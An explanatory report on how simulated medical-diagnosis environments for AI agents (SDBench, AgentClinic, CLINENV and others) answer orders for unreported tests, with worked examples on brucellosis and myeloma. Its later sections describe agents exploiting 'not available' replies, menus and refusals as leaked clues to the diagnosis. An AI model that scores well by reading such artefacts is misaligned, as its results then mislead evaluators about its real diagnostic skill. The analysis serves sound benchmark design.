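# How simulated diagnosis environments answer orders for tests the original case never reported

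## Why do agents order tests that the original case never reported?

A simulated diagnosis environment is a computer exercise in which an AI agent, usually a large language model that can take actions as well as write text, tries to diagnose a patient by asking questions and ordering tests. Most of the environments described here are based on real patients. Researchers take a published case report or a hospital record, hide most of it, show the agent the opening complaint, and let it request the rest piece by piece. This report or record is called the source case. The program that holds it and answers the agent is called the gatekeeper, and is often a language model too.

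Older medical tests of AI give the model all the information at once. An exam question, for example, includes the history, the examination and the laboratory values, so the model never has to decide what to look for. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, compared how well the same models diagnosed patients when given the full record and when they had to request information. They used the records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymised hospital records. Llama 2 Chat, an open model of that period, diagnosed 58.8% of patients correctly when it had all the information and 45.5% when it had to ask for it.

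An agent that chooses its own tests will sooner or later order an unreported test, meaning one with no result in the source case. Every environment therefore needs a reply policy, which is a rule for answering such orders.

### One order, from the agent to the bill

Microsoft AI's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) is one such environment. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built it from 304 consecutive cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025 in its clinicopathological conferences, a teaching series in which physicians reason through a hard case towards a diagnosis.

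One of them concerns a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. Doctors have noted thickened soft tissue behind her abdominal organs, in the middle of her chest and around her heart and vessels. The agent starts with these findings in a vignette of three short sentences. It can then ask about the history or the physical examination, order a test, or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the exercise. In the published transcript the agent is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's own system, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. After fifteen questions the panel's leading hypothesis was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that produces tumour-like swellings and often raises the blood level of an antibody called IgG4, so the agent ordered a test of her serum IgG4 concentration.

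The order went as free text to SDBench's gatekeeper, o4-mini, an OpenAI model that can see the whole case file, including the final diagnosis. Physicians wrote its rules, which let it disclose only what a clinician could have learned from the ordered test. It may not interpret results, and it refuses orders that are too vague to carry out. For example, it accepts "CBC" (a complete blood count) but not "blood work".

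The gatekeeper found no value for serum IgG4 in the file, so it returned a synthetic result, which is one that the environment writes itself instead of taking from the source case. The result was 62 milligrams per decilitre, against a reference range of 4 to 86. The agent had no way of knowing that it was synthetic. In its next summary, the agent moved IgG4-related disease from first place to third and put Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which a type of immune cell builds up in the tissues, at the top. It then ordered a biopsy, X-rays of the leg bones and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene, and correctly diagnosed Erdheim-Chester disease.

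Two further programs score the encounter. One, a cost estimator, translates each free-text order into a standard American billing code and looks up its price in a health system's 2023 price list. It finds a code for more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimates a price for the rest. Questions to the patient cost a flat $300 per visit. The money is virtual, according to *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account for general readers, but it discourages an agent from ordering every test. The estimator charges for all the tests ordered, so an invented IgG4 level is billed the same way as a measured one.

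The judge, another language model (OpenAI's o3), scores the agent's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would then stay largely the same.

### Why the result is missing

Authors write case reports to teach, so they keep the findings that lead to the diagnosis, along with some that made it hard to reach, and drop routine results that nobody would learn from. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which built a benchmark from 510 published case reports, lists among its limitations that the reports are "selective summaries". Its extraction yielded about 11.6 documented events per case, covering history, examination, imaging, laboratory work, treatment and outcome. Some environments have far less to draw on. *MedicalOS* (Zhu and Wu, 2025) ran its system on 214 cases from AgentClinic-MedQA,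 whose invented patients come from medical licensing exam questions, and counted an average of 2.49 test results per patient. With so few results on file, even an agent's routine order can be for a test the case never reported.

Hospital records are much fuller. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) set aside 863 cases to test its environment, DiagGym. The average patient in those cases had about 41 recorded examinations, 28 of them laboratory results. But a record holds results only for tests that somebody ordered, and doctors order tests based on what they suspect at the time. An agent that suspects something else will soon order a test that isn't in the record, especially in imaging, where the same patients had about two studies each.

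Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*. Their agent worked through 546 emergency admissions five times each. When it requested a CT scan, the record contained a report 72% of the time; for ultrasound the figure was 63%. The remaining requests had no report, although the patients all had one of twelve well-known emergency diseases, such as appendicitis or pulmonary embolism. Hager and colleagues had reduced the problem by including only patients with one of four abdominal diseases that standard tests can tell apart, and by making sure that their dataset contained those tests. This helps an agent that follows the usual work-up but does little for one that orders tests for other diseases.

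Agents are more likely to order a test the case never reported when they write orders in free text, because they can name any test in medicine, at any level of detail. A fixed menu makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. The environment in *Safe to Stop?* (2026) offers only 12 groups of actions, including laboratory studies, electrocardiography and imaging, but it still needed a special code for "no recorded result".

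Even an agent that knows the diagnosis and orders sensibly will request tests that the case report doesn't include. Wang and colleagues told their agents the final diagnosis at the start and asked them only to recover the steps that had led to it. Between 25% and 35% of the agents' requests, depending on the model, returned no documented finding. This figure somewhat overstates the share of unreported tests, because it includes questions about history and treatment, and because the gatekeeper in DiagTrace releases each finding only once, so a repeated request can also return nothing.

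### Never done, or done and left out

A result may be missing because nobody did the test, or because the hospital did it and the result was dropped somewhere between the laboratory and the exercise. Readers usually cannot tell which from the source case alone. The "synthetic" label on the woman's IgG4 level shows that the gatekeeper found no value in the published case, but her doctors may still have measured one.

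When a case report lacks a test result, the obvious explanation is that its author left it out. Builders who start from hospital records also leave results out. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, followed DiagGym in keeping only examinations from the 24 hours before admission to the 24 hours after it, and only the first of each kind. A scan from the patient's third day in hospital is therefore missing from the environment, even though a radiologist read it and filed a report.

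The distinction affects whether anyone could find the true result. If the hospital did the test, a researcher with access to the full chart might recover the result. If nobody did the test, there is only a counterfactual result, which is the one the real patient would have had if tested. Nobody knows that result, and Zhu and colleagues point out that no real patient can be re-examined. The woman with the thickened tissue has since had a diagnosis and presumably treatment, so a blood sample taken today would reflect her condition now rather than when she was being diagnosed.

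This limits how well anyone can check a synthetic result. Qiu and colleagues compared DiagGym's generated results with recorded ones, which exist only for examinations that doctors chose to perform. Good agreement is therefore weaker evidence about tests that nobody thought worthwhile for a patient than about tests that someone had a reason to order, yet the first group is where an environment needs generated results. The data behind *Safe to Stop?* have a related weakness, since most test results carry no reliable time. The paper therefore calls its environment a logged retrospective benchmark and states that it does not simulate what would have followed from other testing decisions.

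Nori and colleagues make the bolder claim that their gatekeeper returns "what would likely have been found had the test been performed". The 62 milligrams per decilitre is a guess at what the test would have shown, or at a real result that the case report left out, and the model that produced it already had the woman's diagnosis, Erdheim-Chester disease.

### Why SDBench stopped answering "Not Available"

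In early pilot studies of SDBench with physicians and language models, Nori and colleagues noticed that "a significant fraction" of requests concerned patient details or test results that the published cases did not contain. The gatekeeper answered these requests with "Not Available", which revealed which questions departed from the original doctors' path and discouraged players from medically sound lines of reasoning that differed from the published one. The gatekeeper therefore now writes a finding consistent with the rest of the case, in numbers or in words, and gives no sign that it is synthetic. A panel of physicians later reviewed a sample of its answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who describe an environment built from hospital records in *ClinVerse*, also worry that agents can learn to exploit the pattern of what is missing when replies are fixed.

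Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many requests fell outside the cases, in the pilot or in the final benchmark, so nobody outside the team knows how large the "significant fraction" was. The closest thing to a count is the transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, in which the authors marked every answer as real or synthetic. By those marks, the gatekeeper invented the results of 3 of the 6 tests and the answers to 9 of the 15 questions. The synthetic answers include the woman's list of medicines and her occupation, so the problem extends well beyond laboratory orders. But this is one run of one agent on one case, which the authors picked because it was the most recent, so it can't be used to estimate the rate across all 304 cases.

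Whether a test counts as unreported depends partly on how strictly the gatekeeper matches the wording of an order to the wording of the record. The gatekeeper labelled the biopsy synthetic but the BRAF result real, even though that result came from staining abnormal cells in a piece of tissue. The tissue must have been taken from the patient, so some kind of biopsy very probably appears in the published case. The agent had ordered a needle biopsy from around the kidney or the aorta, with five named stains, and presumably nothing in the file matched that closely enough. Any count of unreported tests would also depend on how strictly the gatekeeper matches orders.

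### An invented case: fever, weight loss and back pain

A simpler, invented case makes the replies easier to compare. A man comes to hospital with fever, weight loss and back pain. He has brucellosis, a bacterial infection that people usually catch from livestock or unpasteurised milk and that can settle in the spine. His doctors confirm it with a blood culture, in which the laboratory grows *Brucella* bacteria from a sample of his blood. The published report includes the positive culture but no results for two other blood tests. One is *Brucella* serology, which detects antibodies against the bacterium. The other is serum protein electrophoresis, which separates the proteins in the blood and can reveal the abnormal antibody that most myelomas produce. Myeloma is a cancer of the bone marrow that can also cause back pain and weight loss.

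The agent sees only the three complaints, and it orders both tests. It is reasonable to suspect an infection or cancer of the spine in such a patient, and a careful doctor might well check for both.

The case doesn't indicate why the two results are missing. The doctors may never have requested serology, because the culture had already confirmed the diagnosis. They may have run the electrophoresis early on, found nothing, and left it out of the write-up as a distraction. Or they may have run the serology without reporting it and never ordered the electrophoresis. In a man with culture-proven brucellosis, the serology would very likely have been positive, and the electrophoresis would very likely have shown no sign of myeloma. The gatekeeper has to answer both orders from a file that contains the positive culture and the final diagnosis but no result for either test.

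## What can the gatekeeper reply, and which environments use which reply?

When the agent orders *Brucella* serology and serum protein electrophoresis, the gatekeeper must first search the file for each result. It applies its reply policy only to a result it doesn't find, and the search can go wrong.

### Matching an order to the file

The same test can have several names. An agent ordering electrophoresis might write "serum protein electrophoresis", "SPEP" or "myeloma screen". A myeloma screen is a panel, a group of tests that a laboratory runs on one order, and it usually includes tests besides electrophoresis. "*Brucella* testing" is even vaguer, since it could mean serology, culture or both.

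*CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,509 hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV and casts the agent as the attending physician, who chooses treatments as well as diagnosing. The gatekeeper is a language model that acts as the laboratory. It receives the agent's order in ordinary language, along with the labels of all the tests on file at that point in the hospital stay, and picks out the labels that match, allowing for abbreviations, synonyms and panels. It returns the value, unit and reference range for each match. In one transcript, the order "Complete Blood Count (CBC)" returned the haemoglobin level and three other red-cell measurements, and the next order, for iron studies, matched nothing.

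If the match is too strict, the gatekeeper overlooks a result that the file contains. Suppose the agent orders a "*Brucella* culture" and the file lists the positive result under "blood culture". A gatekeeper that misses the connection may reply that the decisive test is not available. If it reports missing tests as normal, it will say that nothing grew, which contradicts the file. If it writes a fitting result for missing tests, it will invent a culture result although a real one exists. If the match is too loose, the gatekeeper may answer an order for serology with the positive culture because both tests look for *Brucella*. The agent then receives the diagnosis from a test it never ordered.

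Published transcripts contain mismatches of this sort. *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) prints an exchange in which the agent orders a basic metabolic panel, a standard set of eight blood values. The reply omits two of them, glucose and calcium, without comment. It also adds four values that are not in the panel, namely three liver values and lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that rises with tissue damage.

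In the transcript from Lu and colleagues, the agent asks the nurse, another language model with its own share of the record, whether the patient has had an endoscopy of the upper gut. The nurse finds no documentation of one, although the hospital had performed one earlier in the stay. The hospital's procedure code describes it as "Other endoscopy of small intestine", which the nurse may not have matched to the agent's question. Or the nurse may never have had the code, because the environment uses it to score the agent's decisions.

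Splitting the record between several models can also hide a result from an agent that asks the wrong one. In CLINENV, the laboratory model holds blood tests and microbiology, while the nurse holds the radiology summaries. An agent that orders a CT scan from the laboratory will presumably be told that there is no result, even when the nurse has the summary.

Results can also disappear before the agent orders anything, when researchers convert the source case into a searchable form. *EviDx* (Zeng, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) uses one language model to turn the case text into a structured record and a second to compare that record with the text, sentence by sentence, and restore whatever the first left out. *CDEG* (Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026) deliberately removes content from its hospital cases that directly reveals the diagnosis. For the man with brucellosis, such a rule could well remove the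 positive culture, so the best test for his disease would become an unreported one.

### "Not available"

Once the gatekeeper decides that the file holds no result, the simplest reply is to say so. A program can do this with an empty field (a null value), a fixed code or a sentence. In the example, both orders get the same answer, and the agent learns nothing about the man's antibodies or blood proteins. An environment uses replay if it returns only recorded results and answers every other order this way.

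CLINENV's technical description calls for a "null response", but when the agent in the transcript ordered iron studies, it received the reply "The test was not ordered or did not result for this patient." This wording doesn't distinguish a test that nobody did from one that produced no result. It can also be false, because the laboratory model is given results only up to the current stage of the stay and would presumably give the same answer about a test that the hospital ran two days later. The patient in the transcript had anaemia with small red cells, for which iron studies are an ordinary next step. The agent asked for them again at the following stage, naming the individual tests, and got the same reply.

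CDEG is Dai and colleagues' method for helping agents learn from earlier cases which evidence matters. They use one standard message for any patient information that the case lacks, and they instruct the doctor agent in its prompt not to infer a positive, negative or normal finding from an unavailable result. The agent should therefore not treat a missing serology result as negative, though the model may not obey the instruction.

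### Refusal

A gatekeeper can also reject the order itself, for example because it is too vague, as when SDBench turns down "blood work". If the agent in the brucellosis case asked for "blood tests for infection", the gatekeeper would refuse and the agent would have to name a test. Once the agent asks for *Brucella* serology by name, the gatekeeper needs another reply, because the file still has no result for that test.

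The other reason to refuse a test is that the patient doesn't need it. In *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 333 cases written by clinicians, only two of the 132 stored replies for specific studies give this reason, marking the study as "not indicated". To refuse the electrophoresis on these grounds, a gatekeeper would have to judge that a man with fever, weight loss and back pain doesn't need it, and a doctor who knew only those three complaints might disagree.

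### A normal result by default

Under a default-normal reply, the gatekeeper reports any test missing from the original case as normal. The man's serology then comes back negative for *Brucella* antibodies, which is very likely false, and his electrophoresis shows no abnormal protein, which is very likely true. The agent receives both answers in the same form as a real result.

AgentClinic is the best-known example. Its gatekeeper for tests, the measurement agent, is a language model that receives the examination findings and test results on file. Its prompt says that if the requested results are not among them, "you can respond with Normal Readings". This wording allows the reply but doesn't require it, so the model might sometimes reply in another way. Only the program that marks the final answer has the diagnosis, so the measurement agent can detect that a normal result would be wrong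 only if the other results on file suggest it. The instruction probably applies often in the cases that AgentClinic takes from exam questions, because those have few results on file.

In *ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the gatekeeper defaults to "normal" only for some tests. A program picks a disease from a database that links diseases to symptoms, and a language model writes a patient to match. The gatekeeper, called the examiner, sees a description of the disease. It is instructed to answer "normal" for examinations unrelated to the disease, and to write a medically plausible report for any other examination that lacks data. It reports values only as normal, elevated or reduced, never as exact numbers.

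Under this rule the serology would come back positive, because it tests for the disease the man has. The electrophoresis result is harder to predict. The test looks for myeloma, which he doesn't have, so the examiner might treat it as unrelated and answer "normal". But a long infection can raise many kinds of antibody at once, which can appear on electrophoresis as a broad hump rather than the narrow spike of myeloma. If the examiner accounts for this, it might report the hump instead. The rule depends on what counts as "unrelated", which the prompt leaves the model to judge.

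The examiner must also tag each result as positive or negative. In the prompt's example, an electrocardiogram with a normal rhythm and rate is tagged "Positive". Tang and colleagues count positive findings when they measure how efficiently an agent gathers information. If the examiner copies this example, some normal results may therefore count as useful discoveries.

### A result written on the spot

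The gatekeeper can instead write a synthetic result when the agent orders the test, and make it fit the rest of the case. For the serology, it might report an antibody titre of 1:640, above the 1:160 that laboratories commonly treat as positive. (A titre is the greatest dilution of the blood sample at which the test still detects the antibody.) For the electrophoresis, it might report no abnormal band. SDBench does this with a language model that knows the diagnosis, and DiagGym does it with a model trained on hospital records.

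In *GraphDx*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an environment called ClinicSim to test a diagnostic agent that consults a graph of diseases, symptoms and tests. ClinicSim's result generator reads the patient's profile. If the profile lacks the requested test, the generator is prompted to "generate the most CONSISTENT result based on the patient's condition". It must return only the requested result, without any diagnosis or interpretation.

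Elsewhere in the same paper, Tan and colleagues instead say that the generator gives a missing value a "normal" or "unknown" status consistent with the patient's overall condition. For the man's serology, the prompt points to a positive result, but this description would allow only "normal" or "unknown". The prompt is probably the better guide to what agents received, since it is the model's actual input. Because a description can differ from the prompt in this way, a one-line summary of an environment is weak evidence about its replies.

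A gatekeeper that writes results on the spot can answer any order, however unusual. But two agents that order the same test for the same patient may receive different values unless the environment saves the first answer and reuses it.

### A result written in advance

Researchers can avoid that variation by writing synthetic results before the exercise begins and storing them with the case. Every agent that orders the test receives the same answer, and the researchers can check it beforehand. But they have to guess what agents will order. In the brucellosis case, they would probably think of serology. The electrophoresis is easier to miss, and if they haven't written a result for it, the gatekeeper has to use one of the other replies.

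KlinikeBench shows how large this gap can be. A language model wrote its stored replies, and the team screened them for explicit mentions of the diagnosis. The replies cover 101 kinds of study, such as electromyography, which records the electrical activity of muscles, but most kinds have a reply in only one case. Fang and colleagues counted 3,550 pairings of a tool with a case, and only 132 of them, less than 4%, have a stored reply. At least 201 of the 333 cases have no stored study result at all. Many of the other tools need no result, such as those for writing a prescription or referring the patient, so the share of test orders without a stored answer is smaller than these figures suggest.

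When a case has no stored result, KlinikeBench's reply depends on which tool the agent uses. Ordering a laboratory test returns an acknowledgement but no measurement. If the agent then asks for a particular result that doesn't exist, it may receive "not_available". If it uses the general tool for retrieving ordered tests, it can receive a made-up result labelled as mocked. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, come back as fixed values that are the same for every patient and aren't labelled as defaults. An agent could receive all these kinds of reply, along with stored results, in one encounter.

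Labeling mocked results is unusual. SDBench and ClinicSim instruct their models to write invented results as though they were ordinary reports, and AgentClinic's "Normal Readings" carry no label either. A label at least lets the agent decide not to rely on the result.

### A menu that prevents the order

The last approach is to tell the agent what the record contains, or to limit which tests it can order, so that it never asks for anything else. If the menu listed individual tests, the agent in the brucellosis case would see a blood culture but no serology or electrophoresis. It could not order either missing test, so the gatekeeper would not have to invent a result or refuse the order.

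In EviDx, the agent requests a menu of available data near the start of each case. Its instructions say, "If data is listed as 'None', do not try to retrieve it." A supervising program uses the same menu to decide when the agent may stop. It sends the agent back to work if the agent has opened too small a share of the listed sections of the record or is still too unsure of its diagnosis. Because the program counts whole sections, the menu may not name every test. If it shows only that laboratory results exist, the agent could still look for serology in a section that contains only the culture.

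Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) restrict the choice more directly in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, where the tests listed in each case determine which ones the doctor agent can request. They used 214 cases from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, to study how hints at critical moments change the diagnoses of a group of cooperating agents.

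Some environments combine a menu with another reply. KlinikeBench gives the agent between 3 and 24 tools per case and rejects calls to any others. CLINENV switches off the whole laboratory tool when the current stage of the stay has no laboratory events, but accepts any order while the tool is on. An environment with broader menu items will more often still need a reply for missing results, as *Safe to Stop?* did.

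### The rules side by side

The table gives the rule each environment applies when it finds no result. Where possible, the rule comes from the prompt given to the gatekeeper or the agent.

| Environment | Described by | Source of the patients | Reply to an unreported test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINENV | Lu and colleagues | Hospital records | Null response, which the agent sees as a sentence saying that no results are available |
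| Test environment for CDEG | Dai and colleagues | Hospital records and exam questions | One standard message that the information is unavailable |
| AgentClinic | Schmidgall and colleagues | Exam questions, hospital records and journal cases | The model "can" answer "Normal Readings" |
| ClinDEF | Tang and colleagues | Patients written by a language model | "Normal" if the test is unrelated to the disease, otherwise a plausible finding |
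| ClinicSim | Tan and colleagues | Exam questions and hospital records | The most "CONSISTENT" result according to the prompt; "normal" or "unknown" according to the paper's description |
| SDBench | Nori and colleagues | Published hospital case conferences | A finding consistent with the case, without a label; refusal if the order is too vague |
| KlinikeBench | Fang and colleagues | Cases written by clinicians | A stored synthetic result if there is one; otherwise "not_available", a result marked as mocked, or a fixed value, depending on the tool |
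| EviDx | Zeng and colleagues | Journal cases and exam questions | A menu of existing data, with an instruction not to request anything listed as "None" |
| Multi-agent study | Liu and colleagues | Exam questions | Only the tests listed in the case are open to request |

Four of these environments, AgentClinic, ClinicSim, the one for CDEG and the multi-agent study, take patients from MedQA, but each handles orders for unreported tests differently. If the man with brucellosis were one of those patients and the agent ordered serology, AgentClinic would probably return a normal result, while ClinicSim, going by its prompt, would return a positive one. The environment for CDEG would send its standard message, and in the multi-agent study the agent could not order the test. These differences in replies could change the same agent's diagnostic accuracy on the same patients from one environment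 to another.

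## What does "not available" or a refusal tell the agent?

A reply of "not available" contains no medical result, but it can still make a diagnosis more or less likely. A case report on myeloma will almost certainly include the electrophoresis, because the diagnosis partly depends on it, while a report on another disease may well leave it out. An agent that knows this can take a missing electrophoresis as a sign that the patient probably doesn't have myeloma.

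A "not available" reply can be an example of informative missingness, in which the absence of a result is itself evidence about the patient or the diagnosis. In a simulated environment it can also be a form of leakage, which means that the agent gets information about the correct answer from how the environment is built rather than from clinical evidence. The agent can use this information without spelling out its reasoning. A language model may have learned from its training text how case reports are usually written, and an agent trained by trial and error in the environment could learn that a diagnosis is usually wrong when the main test for it comes back "not available".

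### The electrophoresis order in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how large the effect can be. It is simplest to write with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If D is the diagnosis, then:

odds of D after the reply = odds of D before the reply × P(unreported given D) / P(unreported given not D)

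The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the diagnosis is true divided by its probability if the diagnosis is false. A ratio below 1 counts against the diagnosis, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose the agent is told of the fever, weight loss and back pain and gives myeloma a probability of 30%, and that authors report electrophoresis in 95% of myeloma cases and 30% of other cases with these complaints. The test is then unreported in 5% of myeloma cases and 70% of the others, so the likelihood ratio of "not available" is 0.05/0.70, or about 0.07. The odds of myeloma fall from 0.43 to 0.03, and its probability from 30% to about 3%.

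Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such patients, 300 have myeloma, and 15 of those lack an electrophoresis result. Of the other 700, 490 lack one. The agent therefore receives "not available" for 505 patients, only 15 of whom have myeloma.

Electrophoresis of the blood misses some myelomas, so a real, normal result might have been weaker evidence against myeloma than the missing result. If electrophoresis looks normal in 20% of patients with myeloma and 97% of the others, a normal result lowers the probability of myeloma from 30% to about 8%, a smaller drop than the missing result causes.

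The effect depends on how much more often authors report the test in one group than in the other. If they reported electrophoresis in only 60% of myeloma cases, "not available" would lower the probability of myeloma to about 20%. The probability would not change if they reported it equally often whatever the diagnosis.

### When the missing test is for the right disease

"Not available" can also count against the correct diagnosis, as it does when the agent orders *Brucella* serology for the man with brucellosis. Suppose the agent gives brucellosis a probability of 20%, and authors report serology in 80% of brucellosis cases and 10% of others. "Not available" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22, which lowers the probability of brucellosis to about 5%.

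The agent could recover by ordering a blood culture, since the file contains the positive result, but it now has less reason to test for *Brucella*. The sequence of orders also matters. If the agent had seen the positive culture first, the missing serology would have meant little, because the culture made serology unnecessary.

If the assumed rates are right, this reasoning will improve the agent's accuracy over many cases, but the agent will do worse on patients like this man, whose doctors reached the diagnosis by a different test from the one it expected. The score also becomes a poorer measure of diagnostic skill, because part of it comes from predicting what authors publish.

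At least one environment tells its agent to reason this way. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,896 published case reports, averaging about 5.4 documented tests each, into environments for generating training data. When an agent orders a test that isn't in the report, the gatekeeper replies that it is unavailable. The agent's prompt describes this reply as "a signal that you cannot confirm your current leading hypothesis through the expected pathway" and tells the agent to consider diagnoses that it can check with other tests. An agent that followed this advice in the brucellosis case might turn away from the correct diagnosis after its first order.

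The way Hsu and colleagues select training data may reinforce the habit. They cut off each recorded attempt after the last turn at which the agent's leading diagnosis was at least as close to the published one as its first guess. This keeps changes of direction that lead towards the published diagnosis and tends to remove those that lead away from it. The paper doesn't report how often its trained models change their diagnosis after an "unavailable" reply.

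Dai and colleagues tell their agent not to infer any finding from a missing result, but even this doesn't stop the leakage. The agent can follow that instruction, concluding nothing about the man's antibodies, and still reason that a report of a brucellosis case would probably have included the test.

### Editing, testing decisions and gaps in the data

A test result can be missing because an author left it out, a doctor never ordered the test, or the data have a gap. The agent usually gets the same reply in all three cases, although the evidence behind it differs.

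Authors know the final diagnosis when they choose what to print, so their omissions depend directly on it. An agent that benefits from these omissions is using leaked information, because no doctor at the bedside could have had it.

Doctors who decide not to order a test usually don't know the diagnosis yet, but they have seen the patient, and their decision reflects things the record may not mention, such as how ill the patient looked. A missing test can therefore reveal some of the original doctor's judgement to the agent. A doctor who takes over a patient can legitimately learn from what a colleague ordered, but in an exercise meant to test whether the agent can choose tests for itself, the same information lets it copy the original doctor.

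Gaps in the data are harmless if they affect all diagnoses equally. If a program loses one result in ten at random while converting the records, the likelihood ratio of that loss is 1. But an environment that keeps only the first day of results will more often lack the decisive test for diseases that doctors tend to confirm late in the hospital stay, so its gaps depend on the diagnosis.

A missing result can even point towards the correct diagnosis. If Dai and colleagues' rule for removing revealing content deleted positive *Brucella* cultures, a culture order would return "not available" more often for patients with brucellosis than for others. That reply would then have a likelihood ratio above 1 for brucellosis, and an agent trained in that environment could learn to treat it as evidence for the disease.

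Zhu and colleagues measured something similar in written case summaries. They trained a simple text classifier to pick the patient's diagnosis from 50 disease groups. It was right 49.1% of the time on the original summaries and 49.5% when they deleted the diagnosis terms. When they replaced those terms with a placeholder instead, accuracy rose to 52.5%, probably because the number and position of the placeholders showed how often and where the text had named the diagnosis.

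The choice between placeholder and deletion made almost no difference to the two language models that were tested in the same way but had not been trained on the masked summaries. This suggests that an agent trained inside an environment may exploit such a pattern more than an agent that sees it for the first time, but summaries and test orders differ enough that the comparison is only a hint.

### What hospital records show about test orders

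The best evidence that doctors' testing decisions carry information comes from a study of hospital records. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) analyzed the records of 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals over one year in 2005–2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they examined whether having the test on record predicted a patient's survival about three years later. Their model included the patient's age, sex and race but not the test result.

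Whether a patient had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, or 86%. For 211 of them, patients who had the test were more likely to die, presumably because doctors order more tests for people who seem ill. For the other 22, including cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which these hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. A missing test can therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on the test.

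With so many patients, even a weak association can be statistically significant, so the size of the effect matters more. About a third of the patients had a white blood cell count, and after adjustment for age, sex and race, their odds of death were 1.45 times those of patients without one. The unadjusted survival figures imply that about 3.9% of patients without a count died, compared with 5.0% of all patients. The absence of a count therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.8 for death. This is much weaker evidence than the ratio of 0.07 assumed for electrophoresis and myeloma, but doctors order white blood cell counts for many reasons. An unusual test aimed at one disease should reveal more about whether the doctor suspected that disease.

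The time of an order could predict survival better than the result. Among patients with a normal white-cell count who were tested at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Doctors seldom take blood in the middle of the night unless they are worried. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 tests where the timing or the result improved the prediction.

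*Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Severely ill patients, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in the healthiest class.

These studies measured survival and general health, whereas a diagnostic agent has to name a disease. However, Agniel and colleagues cite earlier research in which models predicted diagnoses better when their inputs included which tests doctors had ordered. Their own models were deliberately simple. Part of the effect also reflects the setting, since patients tested at night are more often already hospitalized, but an agent in an environment built from hospital records could exploit the association whatever its cause.

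### Menus and "not indicated" refusals

An agent can learn as much from a menu that lists only the tests on file as from a series of "not available" replies, and it can do so before ordering anything. In the brucellosis case, the agent could apply the same calculation to the electrophoresis missing from the menu, and the blood culture on the menu would show that the doctors thought an infection worth testing for. This information is free even in an environment that charges for tests.

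In EviDx, the environment by Zeng and colleagues, the agent can see what exists in ways other than the menu. If it requests laboratory results without naming a test, the tool returns all the results on file, and the imaging tool works the same way. The agent can therefore learn from one call which laboratory tests the case includes and which it lacks.

The presence of a test in a case file can hint at the diagnosis, as one published EviDx transcript shows. The patient has bleeding from the gut, and the imaging reports include a negative Meckel scan. This scan looks for stomach tissue in a Meckel's diverticulum, a pouch in the small intestine that some people have from birth. Doctors rarely order it for any other reason, so its presence in the file shows that they suspected this condition. An author is also more likely to report a negative scan if it turned out to be misleading, as it did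 here, since the patient had Meckel's diverticulum. The negative result led the agent to a wrong diagnosis when it ran without EviDx's supervising program, but with the program it searched further and found the right one. Nothing in the transcript shows that the agent used the presence of the scan as a clue in either run, but an agent trained on many such cases could learn to.

A menu reveals much less if it is the same for every patient. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues offered six agents the same seven actions for each case (five laboratory panels, the first imaging report and the admission examination), so the list itself revealed nothing about the patient. The agents received "not done" when a result was missing, so they could still learn something from placing an order.

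A "not indicated" refusal leaks information about the diagnosis in the same way as a missing result, and often more strongly. In a simulated case, the gatekeeper, meaning the person or program that decides whether the patient needs the test, may have access to the diagnosis. The more accurate the gatekeeper's decisions are, the more a refusal reveals. Suppose a gatekeeper refuses electrophoresis as "not indicated" in 1% of myeloma cases and 50% of others. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02 for myeloma and lowers the probability of myeloma from 30% to below 1%.

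Refusing a vague order is different, because the decision should depend only on the wording. SDBench's gatekeeper refuses "blood work" whether the patient has myeloma or brucellosis, so the refusal gives the agent no evidence for either disease. This holds only if the gatekeeper is equally strict with every order. Nori and colleagues also have it withhold pathognomonic findings, which are specific enough to establish a diagnosis on their own, until the agent requests the exact confirmatory test. If the gatekeeper became stricter about wording for orders close to the answer, its refusals could become a clue. Whether this happens in practice is unknown.

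### Real hospitals also lack tests

The strongest argument for answering "not available" is that every result the agent sees then comes from the source case, so no made-up number can contradict a real one. A researcher who reads the transcript can also tell which evidence the agent had.

Its defenders can also point out that real doctors often work without a test result. *Laboratory testing improves diagnosis and treatment outcomes in primary health care facilities* recorded 971 laboratory tests ordered at several health centres, of which 250, or 26%, produced no result. The share varied by test, from about 20% of blood slides to 37% of stool examinations. An agent that can't cope with a missing result would be of little use in such places. Hsu and colleagues simulate these conditions by having the gatekeeper attribute a missing test to "equipment maintenance or lack of specialized personnel."

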